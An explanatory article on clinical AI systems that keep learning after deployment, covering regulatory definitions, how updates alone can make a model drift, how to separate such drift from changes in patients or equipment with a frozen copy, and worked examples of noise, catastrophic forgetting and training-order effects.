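# Clinical AI that keeps learning after deployment, and how new data alone can make it drift

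## What is a clinical AI system that keeps learning in use?

A clinical AI system is software that turns data about a patient into something a clinician or a device can act on, such as a risk score, a mark on a scan or an insulin dose. Most such systems use machine learning, which means developers fit a model to past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. A continuously learning system keeps updating its model after it enters clinical use, so data from current patients affect the results it gives for later ones. Its behaviour can therefore change even though nobody has redesigned it or given it a new purpose, and this change is called drift from learning. The better-known kind of decay happens when a model stays fixed but its patients, equipment or surrounding practice change. Either can occur in a hospital without the other.

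### Locked and learning models

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators align their approaches, defined a model in its 2022 key-terms document as a mathematical construct that a training algorithm creates by learning from data and that produces a prediction from new input data. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, keeps that definition. The numbers inside a model are called its parameters, or weights. A simple risk model may have ten parameters, while a neural network that reads scans may have many millions.

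In a locked model, those numbers do not change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for the American market, distinguished locked from adaptive algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. In that paper, a locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA's current glossary keeps the distinction and lists "adaptive model" and "lifelong learning" as synonyms for continual machine learning.

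A locked model gives the same output for the same input, but its score for a patient can still double overnight because a fall in the patient's blood pressure has changed the input. To find out whether a model has learned anything, one has to run exactly the same record through it again and compare the results. This check is harder to interpret for generative models, which compose text or images, because their output may vary between runs even when every parameter stays fixed. That problem is still mostly theoretical for regulated devices, since the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

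The FDA also split adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. The algorithm first learns how to change, for example from cases newly added to a training database, and is updated when the new version goes into service. A system can therefore learn for months without affecting any patient.

### From scheduled retraining to every patient

Systems that learn differ mainly in how often a new version replaces the old one and whether a person has to approve the replacement. In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) use "adaptive" for both near-real-time parameter changes and periodic batch retraining. They argue that regulators should consider the difference because the frequency and scope of change affect the risk. IMDRF similarly sorts models into those with no planned updates, those with discrete updates and those that implement their own updates.

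Systems that are only occasionally repaired are closest to the locked end. The lightest repair is recalibration, which maps the old model's scores to new values and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A heavier repair refits the whole model. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) observed in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that real updates to clinical prediction models had generally been one-off repairs like these.

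The next kind of system is retrained on a schedule. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated nine schedules, from weekly to once every three years, on 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital. A developer can also update a model when a statistical test detects a change in the incoming data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) found that this worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, a window that allowed for delays in obtaining and reporting outcomes.

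*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* describes the NeoMedSys platform, where radiologists correct the labels and outlines on new scans, and the corrected cases are used for near-real-time retraining. The guide discourages retraining without that human supervision.

Online learning, in which the system updates after each new case or small batch, is at the far end of the scale. *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered* (Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues, 2022) described medical software that changes in real time, without controlled version releases, as still in its infancy. Feng and colleagues rate the available performance guarantees as strong for one-time updates but only medium for online recalibration of simple models, and they warn that online methods in general may offer weak guarantees or none. Even these ratings assume that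 incoming patients are independent draws from the population the system is meant to serve.

### Learning from everyone and learning one patient

Systems also differ in which patients an update affects. If all patients share one set of parameters, a case recorded one day can change another patient's score the next. Other systems keep separate adjustments for each person. For example, an automated insulin delivery system may predict its wearer's glucose from sensor readings, meals and planned exercise. If it also tunes itself to that wearer, any errors it learns affect only that wearer.

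Adaptation to a single hospital or clinic falls in between. IMDRF distinguishes customisation, in which a site picks settings from a range the maker has already validated, from localisation, in which the model is retrained on local data. Only localisation involves new learning. Carolan and colleagues similarly distinguish continuously learning systems, in which parts of the trained network change without anyone directing the change, from instruments that calibrate themselves to conditions such as room temperature, though the two may look alike.

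Drift from learning can arise at any of these levels. Shared parameters spread it furthest, though, and no single patient's chart would reveal it.

### The goal, the loss and the label

Feng and colleagues' running example is a hypothetical system that warns of sudden drops in hospital patients' blood pressure. It was inspired by a commercial product, the Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index from Edwards. The health goal is to protect patients from the harm that low blood pressure does to the brain, heart and kidneys. No update can compute that harm directly, so developers use two substitutes for it.

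One substitute is the loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's predictions are from the target values. Training changes the parameters to lower this score. The other substitute is the label, the recorded outcome used as the target. In this example, the label is whether the monitor logged an episode of low pressure after the prediction. The FDA calls the ideal label a reference standard, the best available method of establishing a patient's true state.

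Routine hospital records often fall short of that ideal. Feng and colleagues describe an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care, where the diagnosis depends partly on judgement. The people assessing the patients had to work without seeing the model's predictions, which might have swayed them. Researchers can arrange such precautions by hand for a single update, but a system that updates every week has to use the data it gets, and the most readily available clinical data contain gaps and misclassified outcomes.

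Updates adjust a learning system to reduce its loss against recorded labels, not to meet the health goal directly. How well this serves the goal depends on the loss formula and the records, so updates can move the system further from it even if the designers never change the goal.

### One update step

Many models, neural networks among them, learn by gradient descent. A single step looks like this:

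θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ is the set of parameters before the update, θ′ is the set after it, and L is the loss on the new cases. For each parameter, the gradient ∇L gives how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The minus sign means that each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size η, also called the learning rate, controls how far it moves.

Suppose the blood-pressure warning comes from a logistic model, which adds up weighted measurements and a constant, then converts the total into a probability. With the usual loss for such models, the gradient for the constant is the predicted risk minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if an episode occurred and 0 if it did not. If a patient scores 30% and has no episode, the gradient is 0.30. With a deliberately large step size of 0.1, the constant falls by 0.03, and the next patient with identical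 measurements scores 29.4%, counting only the change in the constant. If the first patient had had an episode, the gradient would have been −0.70 and the next score 31.5%. With an alarm threshold of 30%, the first patient's outcome therefore determines whether the alarm sounds for the second.

The system's design stayed the same between those two patients: its architecture (the form of the calculation), inputs, loss function, update rule and intended use. Only the parameters changed, and this changed the outputs. The FDA sorted modifications of medical AI into changes of performance, inputs and intended use. It classed retraining on new data of the same type, from the same intended population, as a change of performance. Drift from learning is also a change of performance. If a system began to accept a new kind of measurement, or to serve children where it had served adults, its design would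 have changed as well.

Some systems learn without gradients. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) retrained a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, on a growing store of cases. Retraining replaces the old trees instead of adjusting weights, but the division between what stays fixed and what changes is the same as in gradient-based systems.

### Measuring what the system does

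A learning system's outputs can change even when its design does not, so only measurement can show whether it still works. The table below gives invented results for 1,000 patients, whom the blood-pressure model has sorted into four levels of risk. Staff receive an alert when a patient's predicted risk is at or above the alert threshold of 30%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Had an episode | Had no episode | Alert? |
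|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 | No |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 | No |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 105 | Yes |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 200 alerts |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 75 of 100, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here 125 of 900, or about 14%. Both depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 60% would cut the false positive rate to about 2%, but it would also cut sensitivity to 30%.

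A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of breast cancer, about 20 of them should turn out to have the disease. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated because the share of patients who had an episode matches the predicted risk in every group, at 2% in the first, 5% in the next, and so on.

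The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the percentages rank patients, not on their actual values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here it is 0.84.

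An update can worsen some of these measures without changing others. If it halves every predicted risk, the order of the patients does not change, so the AUC stays at 0.84 and monitoring it alone would not reveal the problem. But only the top 50 patients would then reach the 30% threshold, so sensitivity would fall from 75% to 30% and 45 more patients would have an episode without warning. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can be even more misleading, because a model that never raised an alert would be right for 900 of these 1,000 patients.

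Many results on online learning guarantee that the evolving model will beat the original on average, across the whole target population and over several years. Feng and colleagues point out that the model could still do worse in some groups of patients or during some periods.

Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and tested it on the same held-out patients after every round. Over the first six versions, the only change was that the training data doubled; the hospital it came from and the model's design stayed the same. Sensitivity ranged from 72.3% to 75.3%, a small difference, and was lowest in the initial version.

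### Why developers want learning systems, and why most devices are locked

One reason to let a clinical AI system keep learning is that a locked model can lose accuracy as the hospital around it changes. According to the FDA, an adaptive system could also fit itself to the local patient population or to the way a particular physician uses it, and could improve as data accumulate. Feng and colleagues suggest that updating continually, instead of waiting for a fault to show, might also reduce the number of patients exposed to a badly performing model. Carolan and colleagues see a risk that learning from local data will reinforce biases already present in local care, possibly without adequate oversight.

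The algorithms that the FDA had cleared or approved by 2019 were typically locked, and Afdideh and colleagues reported in October 2026 that marketed devices generally still are. They put the number of AI devices with FDA authorisation at more than 1,500 as of June 2026, while the Congressional Research Service gives about 1,450 for the same month. China does not allow adaptive learning in devices in practical use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). A locked device can still change through separate releases. The maker retrains the model outside clinical use, validates the new version and, where the rules require it, returns to the regulator.

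## How does drift from learning differ from drift caused by outside change?

A learning system is exposed to the same outside changes as a locked one, but it also changes itself. If its results get worse, its maker has to find out which kind of change caused the decline, because undoing an update will not help if the cause is a change in the patients.

### What can change outside the model

A clinical model takes a set of findings, X, and predicts an outcome, Y. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts outside changes by which part of the relationship between X and Y they alter.

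In a covariate shift, the findings that reach the model change, but patients with the same findings still face the same risk. A new mix of patients can cause this. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator. They describe a hypothetical model that detects early Alzheimer's disease from recorded speech. It was trained on native English speakers from one region, and when doctors used it nationally, it flagged healthy people with other accents as impaired. Changes to equipment can have a similar effect. In a real case they cite, a software update to mammography machines altered the images, and an unchanged AI system began to recall three times as many patients.

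In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes an example between two hospitals, not over time. Its model predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, will develop large aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. These developed in 2.4% of the children in Suzhou and 9.7% of those in Fuzhou, and the model's predicted risks did not fit both. If only the frequency had differed, every child's odds would have been about 4.4 times as high in Fuzhou, so a 10% risk at Suzhou's rate would have been about 33% at Fuzhou's. The ranking of the children by risk would stay the same, and the researchers corrected the model by adjusting only its constant.

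In a concept shift, the same findings come to mean something different. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on failing organs. The same test results could then lead to a different label. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one.

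The categories of drift overlap. When a disease becomes more common, the risk for a patient with any given set of findings usually rises too. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and changed how likely an infected person was to die. They also count a manufacturer's decision to move an alarm threshold as concept drift, although this changes the product rather than the outside world. Published lists of drift types therefore do not reliably separate outside change from changes to the system.

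### A fixed model in a moving world

Guan and colleagues review a study that followed seven models predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted from the observed rates as the injury's frequency and its relation to the predictors changed.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) describes frequent retraining as an often impractical response to drift because of computing costs and privacy rules. It instead proposes building a model to withstand the worst future shift within a plausible range, and tests the idea on suicide-risk prediction with records that span the pandemic and changes in diagnostic coding.

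Some locked models also lose performance slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes an experiment in Hong Kong in which researchers trained a separate mortality model on each year's admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model built on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below both the 2017 model (0.878) and the best model, which was built on 2013 data (0.881). However, AUC would not reveal a loss of calibration like that of the kidney models.

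### A moving model in a fixed world

A model's predictions can also change without any outside change. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022), Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues trained the same model several times on the same patient records. Overall performance stayed stable, but results for individual patients differed significantly between runs. Because the data were identical, these differences came from randomness in training. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) likewise notes that two models with indistinguishable AUCs may assign the same patient different risks.

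Most learning systems in a hospital would face both kinds of drift. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a version that updated whenever a test detected a shift did better than a locked one. But longer training at each update led to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from earlier cases. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, warn that the same problem can occur if a manufacturer simply continues training on the latest scans. A new scanner may be a good reason to update a model, but the update may still make it worse at reading images from the old scanner.

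### Separating the two with a frozen copy

To separate these effects, the maker can keep a frozen copy of the approved version and score it on the same current patients as the learning version. Let L stand for the learning version's performance and F for the frozen copy's:

L(today) − F(approval) = [L(today) − F(today)] + [F(today) − F(approval)]

F(today) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the two sides are always equal. L(today) − F(today) is the effect of learning, because both versions face the same patients. F(today) − F(approval) is the effect of outside change, because the version is the same at both dates.

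Suppose a system had an AUC of 0.82 at approval. The learning version now has an AUC of 0.76, and the frozen copy has 0.81 on the same patients. Learning accounts for 0.05 of the total 0.06 drop (0.81 − 0.76). Outside change accounts for the other 0.01 (0.82 − 0.81), which may be no more than sampling error.

Now suppose the learning version still scores 0.82 but the frozen copy has fallen to 0.74. Outside change lowered the score by 0.08, and learning raised it by the same amount. Because the two effects cancel out, a hospital that tracked only the live system would see nothing unusual.

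The closest published method is in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), by FDA staff. The paper defines "learning" as the new version's score minus the previous version's on the current test data. It defines "potential" as how much the previous version's score drops between the old test data and the current data. In a toy example, two systems both improve from 0.6 to 0.8, but one learned nothing and was tested on easier data, while the other improved entirely because of its update.

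Burgon and colleagues also simulated changing populations with a model that classifies chest X-rays. When they let only the model's final layer change, learning stayed below potential and performance gradually fell, so the system was adapting, but too little. In a run with faster population changes, performance was best at the update where potential was lowest. They attribute this more to easier data than to a better model.

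Burgon and colleagues compare each new version with the previous one, not the approved one. If each update lowers the score by 0.01, every comparison shows a small loss that is easy to dismiss, while the gap from a frozen copy of the approved version keeps growing. But comparing with a frozen copy only on today's patients cannot show whether the model has forgotten cases that have become rare. They therefore add "retention", the new version's average score on earlier test sets, with recent sets counting for more.

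### What locking cost two Australian hospitals

The Perth Children's Hospital simulation of retraining schedules included a model that was never updated after its first year of data, effectively a frozen copy. Williams and colleagues measured overall accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of admission and the outcome (1 for admission, 0 for discharge). Lower scores are better, and predicting the hospital's average admission rate for every child would score about 0.161. The model retrained weekly scored 0.113, and the frozen model scored 0.123. The expected calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed rates, was 0.031 (about 3 percentage points) with weekly retraining and 0.052 (about 5 points) without retraining.

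Those five-year averages understate how much the fixed model had worsened by the end. Williams and colleagues also compared the sum of each day's predicted probabilities with the number of children admitted, about 38 a day. In 2019 the fixed model was off by 2.7 beds a day. By 2024 it was off by 10.6, mostly because it predicted too few admissions. The weekly model's error fell to 1.8. The incoming data changed most from January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest COVID-19 wave. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly and used a quarter of the computation.

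*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at another Perth hospital, which treats adults and children. The table applies the frozen-copy sum to both hospitals. For the children's hospital, it compares 2019 with 2024 and uses weekly retraining. For the mixed hospital, it compares the 2016–2017 development data with the 2018–2023 average and uses half-yearly retraining.

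| Hospital and measure | Fixed model, start | Fixed model, later | Retrained model, later | Outside change | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's, AUC (higher is better) | 0.852 | 0.799 | 0.838 | −0.053 | +0.039 |
| Children's, daily bed error (lower is better) | 2.7 | 10.6 | 1.8 | +7.9 | −8.8 |
| Mixed, AUC (higher is better) | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | +0.015 | +0.018 |
| Mixed, calibration error (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | +0.035 | −0.021 |

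At the children's hospital, learning recovered about three quarters of the lost AUC and more than all of the lost accuracy in bed numbers. At the mixed hospital, the fixed model ranked patients better in later years than at the start, but its calibration error roughly quadrupled, so whether outside change harmed it depends on the measure. Some of the apparent loss of calibration may also be an artefact, because a model tends to look well calibrated on its training data.

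Retraining did not fully solve the problem at the mixed hospital, where the retrained models' bed error also rose over the years. Williams and colleagues note that each retraining used all previous data, so data reflecting a large recent shift could still be a small part of the training set.

Both studies used past records, so nobody acted on the predictions. They are good evidence that locking a model has a drawback, at least for predicting admissions in one Australian city, but they cannot show how the same models would behave once staff began responding to the predictions.

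### Where the comparison breaks down

The sum assumes that today's patients and outcomes would have been the same whichever version was running. That assumption fails when the live system changes patients' care. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of sepsis alerts, which can lead to early treatment that simultaneously alters patients' physiology, the tests doctors order, and the link between findings and recorded outcomes.

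In the blood-pressure example, suppose 100 patients will each have an episode unless someone intervenes. The learning version flags 80 of them. The frozen copy, which runs silently, flags 60 of those 80, as it would have at approval. Staff respond to the live alerts and prevent half of the 80 episodes, so the records contain 60 episodes, 40 in patients the learning version flagged and 20 in patients it missed. The frozen copy flagged 30 of these 60 patients.

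| | True sensitivity | Sensitivity from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy at approval | 60% | 60% |
| Frozen copy today | 60% | 50% |
| Learning version today | 80% | 67% |

The frozen-copy calculation would attribute a 10-point loss to outside change, even though the only outside change was the response to the alerts. It would also attribute 17 points to learning instead of 20. An update that used these records would rely on the same contaminated outcomes.

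An overall average can also hide a large loss for one group. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) compared two updates of a model that predicts hospital admission, using 78,475 emergency visits. One was ordinary retraining, and the other also gave the model laboratory results, which only some patients had. Each model then flagged the 20% of visits it rated most likely to end in admission. The update with laboratory results caught more admitted patients overall, but among admitted patients without such results it caught only 4.2%, against 18.8% after ordinary retraining. Adding an input is a redesign, not drift from learning, but an overall gain from learning could hide a similar loss. The comparison with a frozen copy therefore needs to be repeated within groups and, given the instability that Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found,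 patient by patient.

### Is all learning just a response to the world?

One could object that the distinction is empty, because a learning system changes only when it receives data, and the data come from the world. Drift from learning would then be outside change acting indirectly.

A system that keeps learning can drift even when the world has not changed. A hospital may happen to see several unusual patients in one week while its population stays the same, and a system that updates on them will still change. The objection is right about where updates come from, and the causes of drift can be hard to separate. Rotalinti and colleagues call it an open challenge to say how much of a model's decline each type of drift explains. Comparing the system with the frozen copy shows whether today's patients would be better off without the updates, which is a narrower question than where the change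 began.

The two kinds of drift call for different remedies. In the example where the learning version had fallen to 0.76 and the frozen copy stood at 0.81, the maker could restore the approved version and recover 0.05 at once. Rotalinti and colleagues note that the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which list future changes for authorisation in advance, include procedures for reversing harmful updates. In the example where the frozen copy had fallen to 0.74, restoring it would lose 0.08. Stopping all updates would prevent new drift from learning but leave the system exposed to the next change in patients or equipment.

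When outside change causes drift, the repair depends on what changed. After the mammography update, the remedy was to reset the decision threshold for the new software version. A new definition of sepsis requires new labels, because retraining on the old ones would teach the model the old definition again. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, an analysis of a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, which a new baseline risk can correct, from structural drift, which requires re-estimating the predictors' weights. Of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death, 15 differed significantly between earlier and later years. However, a whole model tested on later patients still ranked them well by risk, and its main error was predicting too many deaths. The individual changes had partly cancelled out, and the evidence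 pointed to level drift.

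## How can new data move a system when patients and practice have not changed?

Chance differences between one week's cases and the next can change a learning system, even when a hospital's patients and practice stay the same. The system can also lose what it learned from cases that have stopped arriving, reach a different result because the same cases arrived in another order, or learn from incorrect records. All of this can happen even if the system doesn't influence the outcomes it learns from.

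### An estimate that never settles

The simplest learning system keeps one number, its estimate of the risk for a group of similar patients, and corrects it after each of them:

new estimate = old estimate + s × (outcome − old estimate)

Here s is the step size, and the correction has the same form as the gradient step for the constant in the blood-pressure model, with outcomes again recorded as 1 or 0. Suppose the true risk stays at 10% and the estimate starts at exactly 10%. With a step size of 0.01, a patient who has the event raises the estimate to 10.9%, and a patient who does not lowers it to 9.9%. These changes cancel on average, because nine in ten patients lower the estimate by 0.1 percentage points and one in ten raises it by 0.9. But no single outcome equals 10%, so the estimate keeps changing after every patient.

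To find out how far it strays, one can rewrite the rule as (1 − s) × old estimate + s × outcome. The old estimate depends only on earlier patients, so if patients are independent of one another, the variances of the two parts add up. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). With V for the variance of the estimate, this gives:

V(new) = (1 − s)² V(old) + s² p(1 − p)

After many patients the variance stops changing, so V(new) and V(old) are the same number. Solving for it, and using the fact that 1 − (1 − s)² equals s(2 − s), gives:

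V = s/(2 − s) × p(1 − p)

Factories have used the same rule since 1959 to track whether a production process has gone off target. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, derives the same formula for the variance. For a true risk of 10%, p(1 − p) is 0.09. A step size of 0.01 then gives a variance of 0.00045, or a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. A step size of 0.05 gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 points.

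Suppose the system alerts staff when a patient's estimated risk reaches 12%. These patients have a true risk of 10%, so they should never trigger an alert.

| Step size | Standard deviation of the estimate | Share of the time at or above 12% | Patients needed to close half the gap after a real change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.1 points | about 17% | 69 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 points | about 31% | 14 |

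The false alerts would come in runs, because each estimate is mostly the previous one. The group would go weeks without an alert, and then every patient in it would trigger one. False alerts are much less likely for patients far from the threshold. If the threshold were 30%, an estimate with a step size of 0.01 would have to stray more than nine standard deviations to reach it.

Developers do not simply choose a tiny step because, as the last column shows, a small step keeps the estimate steady but makes it slow to follow a real change. The same trade-off holds for gradient descent on individual cases or small batches. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) proves that, for a well-behaved class of loss functions, a constant step keeps the parameters oscillating around an average instead of converging to a point. *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step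 Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that the size of the region they move in scales roughly with the square root of the step size. This fits the table, where a step five times as large makes the estimate stray a little over twice as far.

Shrinking the step over time would stop the wandering. If the step after the nth patient is 1/n, the estimate is the average of all outcomes so far, and it converges. But after 10,000 patients, one more outcome can move the estimate by at most 0.01 points, so the system is nearly locked. According to *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (2020), neural networks are rarely trained with a step that shrinks toward zero because it is slow, and a constant step can also follow a slowly changing environment. A developer who wants a system to keep adapting therefore has to accept some wandering.

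### Many equally good settings

A neural network can also drift without any change in its overall performance. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied small networks that kept learning after they had mastered their task, from data whose distribution never changed. Many settings of the weights do such a task equally well. If an update moves the network away from these settings, later updates push it back, but nothing pushes it back when it moves from one good setting to another. The network's internal representations, the patterns of numbers by which it encodes an input, therefore kept changing while its performance stayed level. They changed faster when the inputs contained more variation irrelevant to the task.

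*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses the term "representational drift" only for changes like this, which leave task performance unchanged, and distinguishes it from forgetting. Such drift doesn't harm patients by itself, but it could mislead a hospital that monitors a network by comparing its internal patterns with those recorded at approval. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues also found that equally good settings can give different results for the same patient.

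In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how much models of similar accuracy can disagree. They trained 50 copies of each network on each of five kinds of medical image, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. With two exceptions, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy among the copies. Yet the share of cases on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. They also cite a result that two well-calibrated networks trained separately should disagree about as often as each is wrong. In their experiments, copies of more accurate networks did agree more often.

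The choice of model also affects how stable predictions are. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* retrained models 100 times to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. Logistic regression and neural networks often performed about equally well overall, but the networks' risk estimates for individual patients were much less stable. Changing a network's starting weights and the order of its training batches could change a patient's estimated risk about as much as drawing a new set of training patients. The effect was worst near the thresholds at which treatment would change. Logistic regression largely avoids this randomness because a standard fitting procedure gives the same result each time on the same data.

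These experiments retrained each model from scratch, so they apply most directly to systems that are rebuilt on a schedule. A system that updates its current weights does not draw new starting weights each time, but its result still depends on which cases arrive and when.

### Forgetting

Suppose a system retrains on a window of its last 1,000 patients, and a condition affects 1 patient in 1,000. The probability that the window contains no cases is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The probability that it contains exactly one is also about 37%. So nearly three times in four, the system has at most one example to learn from, even though the condition is as common as before. The window would have to include about 3,000 patients to reduce the chance of having no cases to 5%.

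The one-number rule has no sharp cutoff, but it also gives earlier patients less weight. With a step size of 0.01, a patient seen 230 patients ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest one.

In a neural network, forgetting can be far more abrupt. The network uses the same weights for all its predictions, and an update changes them to reduce the loss on the new cases. If a weight also matters for recognising an older kind of case, and the batch contains no such case, the loss doesn't measure how much the update harms that ability, which is how catastrophic forgetting happens. Guan and colleagues warn that in medicine it can create blind spots for rare conditions, disease subtypes or particular groups of patients, affecting future patients who resemble the forgotten cases.

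In *Stable-Drift*, Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) measured this with chest CT scans from two hospitals. They trained a network to tell patients with COVID-19 from patients without it, first on 1,230 patients from Hospital 1 and then on 1,998 from Hospital 2. They tested the network on separate patients from both hospitals. The table gives the share of patients it classified correctly.

| Training of the network | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
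|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 only | 94.24% | 88.17% |
| Then Hospital 2, with no old scans | 51.80% | 95.31% |
| Then Hospital 2, mixed with old scans chosen at random | 92.21% | 90.70% |

After the plain update, the network did worse at Hospital 1 than if it had called every patient there positive, which would have been right for about 60% of them. The test patients were the same before and after the update, and the only difference was which hospital's scans the network had trained on last. When the update included 30,000 images from Hospital 1, about a tenth of the original training images, most of the decline disappeared (third row), which supports the explanation above.

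The Hospital 2 column needs more caution because only about 12% of the test patients there had COVID-19, so a model that called everyone negative would also have scored 88.17%. Plain updating can also reduce accuracy at the new site as well as the old one. A second type of network in the same study forgot less, falling from 93.17% to 71.58% at Hospital 1, but its accuracy per patient at Hospital 2 fell too, from 88.66% to 69.87%.

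The more new data differs from the old, the more accuracy a system can lose on the old data. In *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026), a network's accuracy fell from 99.05% to 26.67% on kidney CT scans and from 90.93% to 32.53% on brain MRI scans after full retraining on a new type of image. When the researchers froze the shared part of the network and trained only small additions for the new type, accuracy on the old scans did not change, but accuracy on the new type was about 4 points lower.

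An update that changes only a few weights can still make a model worse on old data if its earlier predictions depend on those weights. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) trained a medical model that handles both images and text on one dataset and then on a second. With a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50%, compared with 5% for the paper's own method.

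Even while training on one fixed dataset, networks can start misclassifying individual cases they had already learned. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) trained networks on a set of retinal scans and checked after every pass which images each network classified correctly. One type of network learned and then lost roughly 43% of the training images at least once, and another type roughly 24%. Almost all of these images were relearned, because a lost image had about an even chance of being relearned in the next pass. Daga and Ramu stress that this is different from forgetting between tasks. One reason the losses were temporary is that the networks saw every image again on each pass. A system that learns from each patient only once would not see the lost cases again.

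### The order of cases and the local sample

Forgetting gives recent cases more influence, so the order in which patients arrive affects where a system ends up. For example, an estimate might start at 10% and be updated with a step size of 0.01 over 100 patients, 10 of whom have the event. The estimate ends at 7.5% if the 10 events come first and at 13.2% if they come last. Both systems have seen the same patients, but with an alert threshold of 12%, only the second would issue an alert for the next patient. These are the two most extreme orders, and a typical order would give a result in between.

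The differences can be larger with neural networks. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) updated a language model on ten biomedical text datasets in succession, covering tasks such as answering questions about research and sorting papers by topic. They did this in eight orders and tested the final model from each on all ten datasets. With plain updating, average accuracy was 19% after the worst order and 36% after the best. A model trained on all ten datasets together scored 75% to 77%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from learning the tasks one after another, but the order alone changed accuracy by as much as 17 points.

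*Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared five orders of training on five medical imaging datasets and found that a model generally forgot more of the tasks it had learned earlier. Outside medicine, *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) tested models that forecast motion. On one error measure, task order explained 71.3% of the variation in results, and the choice of learning method explained 1.3%. Nearly all of the order effect came from which task was first. When the analysis left out the orders that began with one particular task, ordinary differences between training runs became the largest source of variation on three of the four measures.

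The tasks in these experiments differ from one another far more than successive weeks of data from one hospital do. The experiments show that training order can matter a great deal, but not how much it would matter for a system such as a sepsis alarm at a single site.

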